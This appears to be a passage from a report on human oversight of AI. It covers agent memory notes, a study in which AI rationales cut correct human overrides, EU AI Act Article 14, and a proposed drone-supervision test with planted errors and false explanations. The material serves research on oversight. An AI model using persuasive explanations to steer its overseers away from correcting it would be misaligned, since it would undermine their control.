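In an experiment with 132 people, MemoSync users did significantly better on programming tasks than people whose agents kept notes automatically and people who maintained a notes file by hand. MemoSync users also agreed most with their agents, on average, about what the agents should remember. They took more actions to check and correct the notes but did not report a higher workload. Nine developers then used the tool on their own projects for a week.

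The notes hold rules and preferences, not the agent's reasons for past actions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about explanations. The same layout could work for explanations, listing each decision with the reason given at the time and the evidence for it. An overseer could then use the list to answer a colleague's question, but would still have to notice when a reason was wrong. MemoSync has a separate check, but it runs on the same coding agent as the work it checks, so it could miss the agent's own mistakes.

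### Overruling the AI's advice

Oversight prevents harm only if the overseer overrules the system when it is wrong. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested how explanations affect this in a real competition. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether to pass or reject 48 entries. One group worked alone, another got an AI recommendation for each entry, and a third got the recommendation with a written rationale. According to an earlier version of the paper, Lane's *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), 72 of the evaluators were experts, the entries were ideas for making health care fairer around the world, and the recommendations came from OpenAI's GPT-4.

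Evaluators with AI advice were 19 per cent more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject an idea. They made better decisions than evaluators without advice, whether or not the advice came with a written rationale. Adding rationales made people follow the advice more often but did not improve their decisions further. Rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria influenced evaluators most. The researchers also found signs that rationales led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

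A later version of the work looks at "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on a consultancy's blog, written rationales made these overrides less common, though the article gives no figure for the drop. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press article, similarly reports that people with rationales followed the AI's wrong rejections disproportionately often.

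Okoone reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75 per cent of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54 per cent for people who never saw the advice. Agreement alone would therefore have hidden the problem. As an invented example, suppose that an AI gives 100 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and that two evaluators each overrule it 25 times. One overrules 15 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, and ends up with 75 good decisions. The other overrules 5 wrong ones and 20 right ones, and ends up with 55. They agree with the AI equally often, but their rates of productive override are

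15 ÷ 30 = 50 per cent and 5 ÷ 30 = 17 per cent

The two accounts of the experiment do not fully match. In the 2025 paper, both kinds of advice beat no advice. In Okoone's account, only the unexplained recommendations brought decisions closer to those of a panel of four experts. The later version may have used a different measure of quality. Nobody yet knows which early ideas would have succeeded, so the panel's opinion is only a stand-in for the truth, and an evaluator who disagreed with both the AI and the panel may have been right.

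With rationales, evaluators let fewer weak ideas through but rejected more good ones. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in criterion than in sensitivity. It might be acceptable in a search for fraudulent payments, where a wrongly rejected case gets another look, but in a competition a rejected idea is not reconsidered.

Bakdash and Kantarcioglu (2026) note that people generally find an AI's written explanations understandable, trustworthy and convincing, but that researchers know less about how these explanations affect actual decisions. Their large experiment varied how persuasive the explanations were. Varying persuasiveness is useful because a company that picks the explanation its staff find most convincing may be picking the one that makes them least likely to overrule the AI.

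### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table pairs each with a way to test it, which the Act does not prescribe.

| Article 14 asks that overseers can | A test could |
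|---|---|
| Properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Plant faults and count how many people notice |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Compare how often they accept right and wrong outputs |
| Correctly interpret its output, using the interpretation tools available | Ask what an explanation implies and what it leaves open |
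| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Count correct and mistaken overrides |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Time how long they take to stop it after a fault |

Article 14 sets no minimum level of understanding and does not mention memory, so a system could meet the requirement with an explanation that people understand when they read it but forget by the next morning. An overseer can also know about automation bias and still be misled by a convincing explanation.

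The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that the Act assumes a stable relationship between human competence and what machines can do. It says a rule can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. Dhanorkar and colleagues also expect friction, because developers are supposed to spot anomalies under the law, while their working habits favour speed.

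The requirement does not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Companies therefore have at least a year to test their explanations on the people who will use them.

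### A test that covers understanding, judgement and memory

No study has yet combined supervisory work, planted errors and a delayed memory test. The following design would combine all three, again using drones as the example. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Build a realistic task. Participants supervise four simulated drones for an hour and can open any drone's video, take control or stop a drone. They have a second job, such as answering radio messages. The software makes about 120 decisions in that time.

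2. Recruit for expertise and age separately. The study needs experienced pilots and newcomers, and each group should include people in their thirties and people in their fifties and sixties.

3. Divide participants at random into three groups. All of them see what each drone does. One group gets no explanation, another gets a short message, and the third gets the message with details. The group without explanations is the comparison that the drone study lacked.

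4. Plant errors of different kinds. The test needs every combination in the table below. Errors should also be rare. If half of the decisions are wrong, people soon learn to distrust everything. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI properly gets harder and more expensive as the AI gets more reliable. A test with frequent errors would miss that problem. Six bad decisions out of 120 would be a compromise.

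| | Accurate explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | The drone descends in mist, and the message gives mist as the reason | The drone descends in mist, and the message gives a low battery as the reason |
| Bad decision | The drone follows a ball that its software has labelled a person, and the message is "person detected" | The drone follows a ball, and the message gives an order from the control room that nobody issued |

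5. Record what people check as well as what they decide. For each planted error, the researchers note whether the participant opened the right video, whether the video showed the error, whether the participant recognised it, and whether they acted. This separates an overseer who never looked from one who looked and misread the picture. The two need different help.

6. Take the explanations away. After the hour, participants predict what the drones will do in new situations, such as smoke instead of mist. This measures sustained understanding, and the group without explanations shows how much people learn just from watching.

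7. Test memory at the end of the session and again the next day. Because the first test would itself strengthen memory, each participant should answer about one half of the decisions on the first occasion and the other half on the second, with the halves chosen at random. Participants first report freely what the drones did and why. They then answer specific questions, such as why drone two descended. Recognition comes last, because it shows people the answers. Scorers count the general reason, the exact details and the right drone separately, and also count reasons that participants invented. The group without explanations shows how many reasons people can guess.

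8. Keep everyone in the analysis. Someone who misses every planted error or gives a vague answer is a result, and removing that person makes the design look safer than it is. Researchers can still remove people who did not take part properly, using rules that they publish beforehand.

Such a test needs far more people than the drone study had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in errors caught, a standard calculation asks for about 387 independent judgements in each group. Six judgements from one person are not independent, since a careful person tends to be careful every time. Their worth is

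number of judgements ÷ (1 + (number of judgements − 1) × similarity)

Assuming a similarity of 0.2, six judgements count as 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3 independent ones. Each group then needs about 129 people, and the whole study needs about 387, plus extra to cover those who don't return the next day.

Hardly any organisation could recruit that many drone pilots. A study needs fewer if each pilot uses all three designs, on different missions and in a random order, because each pilot's results with one design can then be compared with the same pilot's results with the others. However, a pilot who has read explanations in one session may remember the reasons in a later one, when the display no longer gives them. This would make the design without explanations look better than it is.
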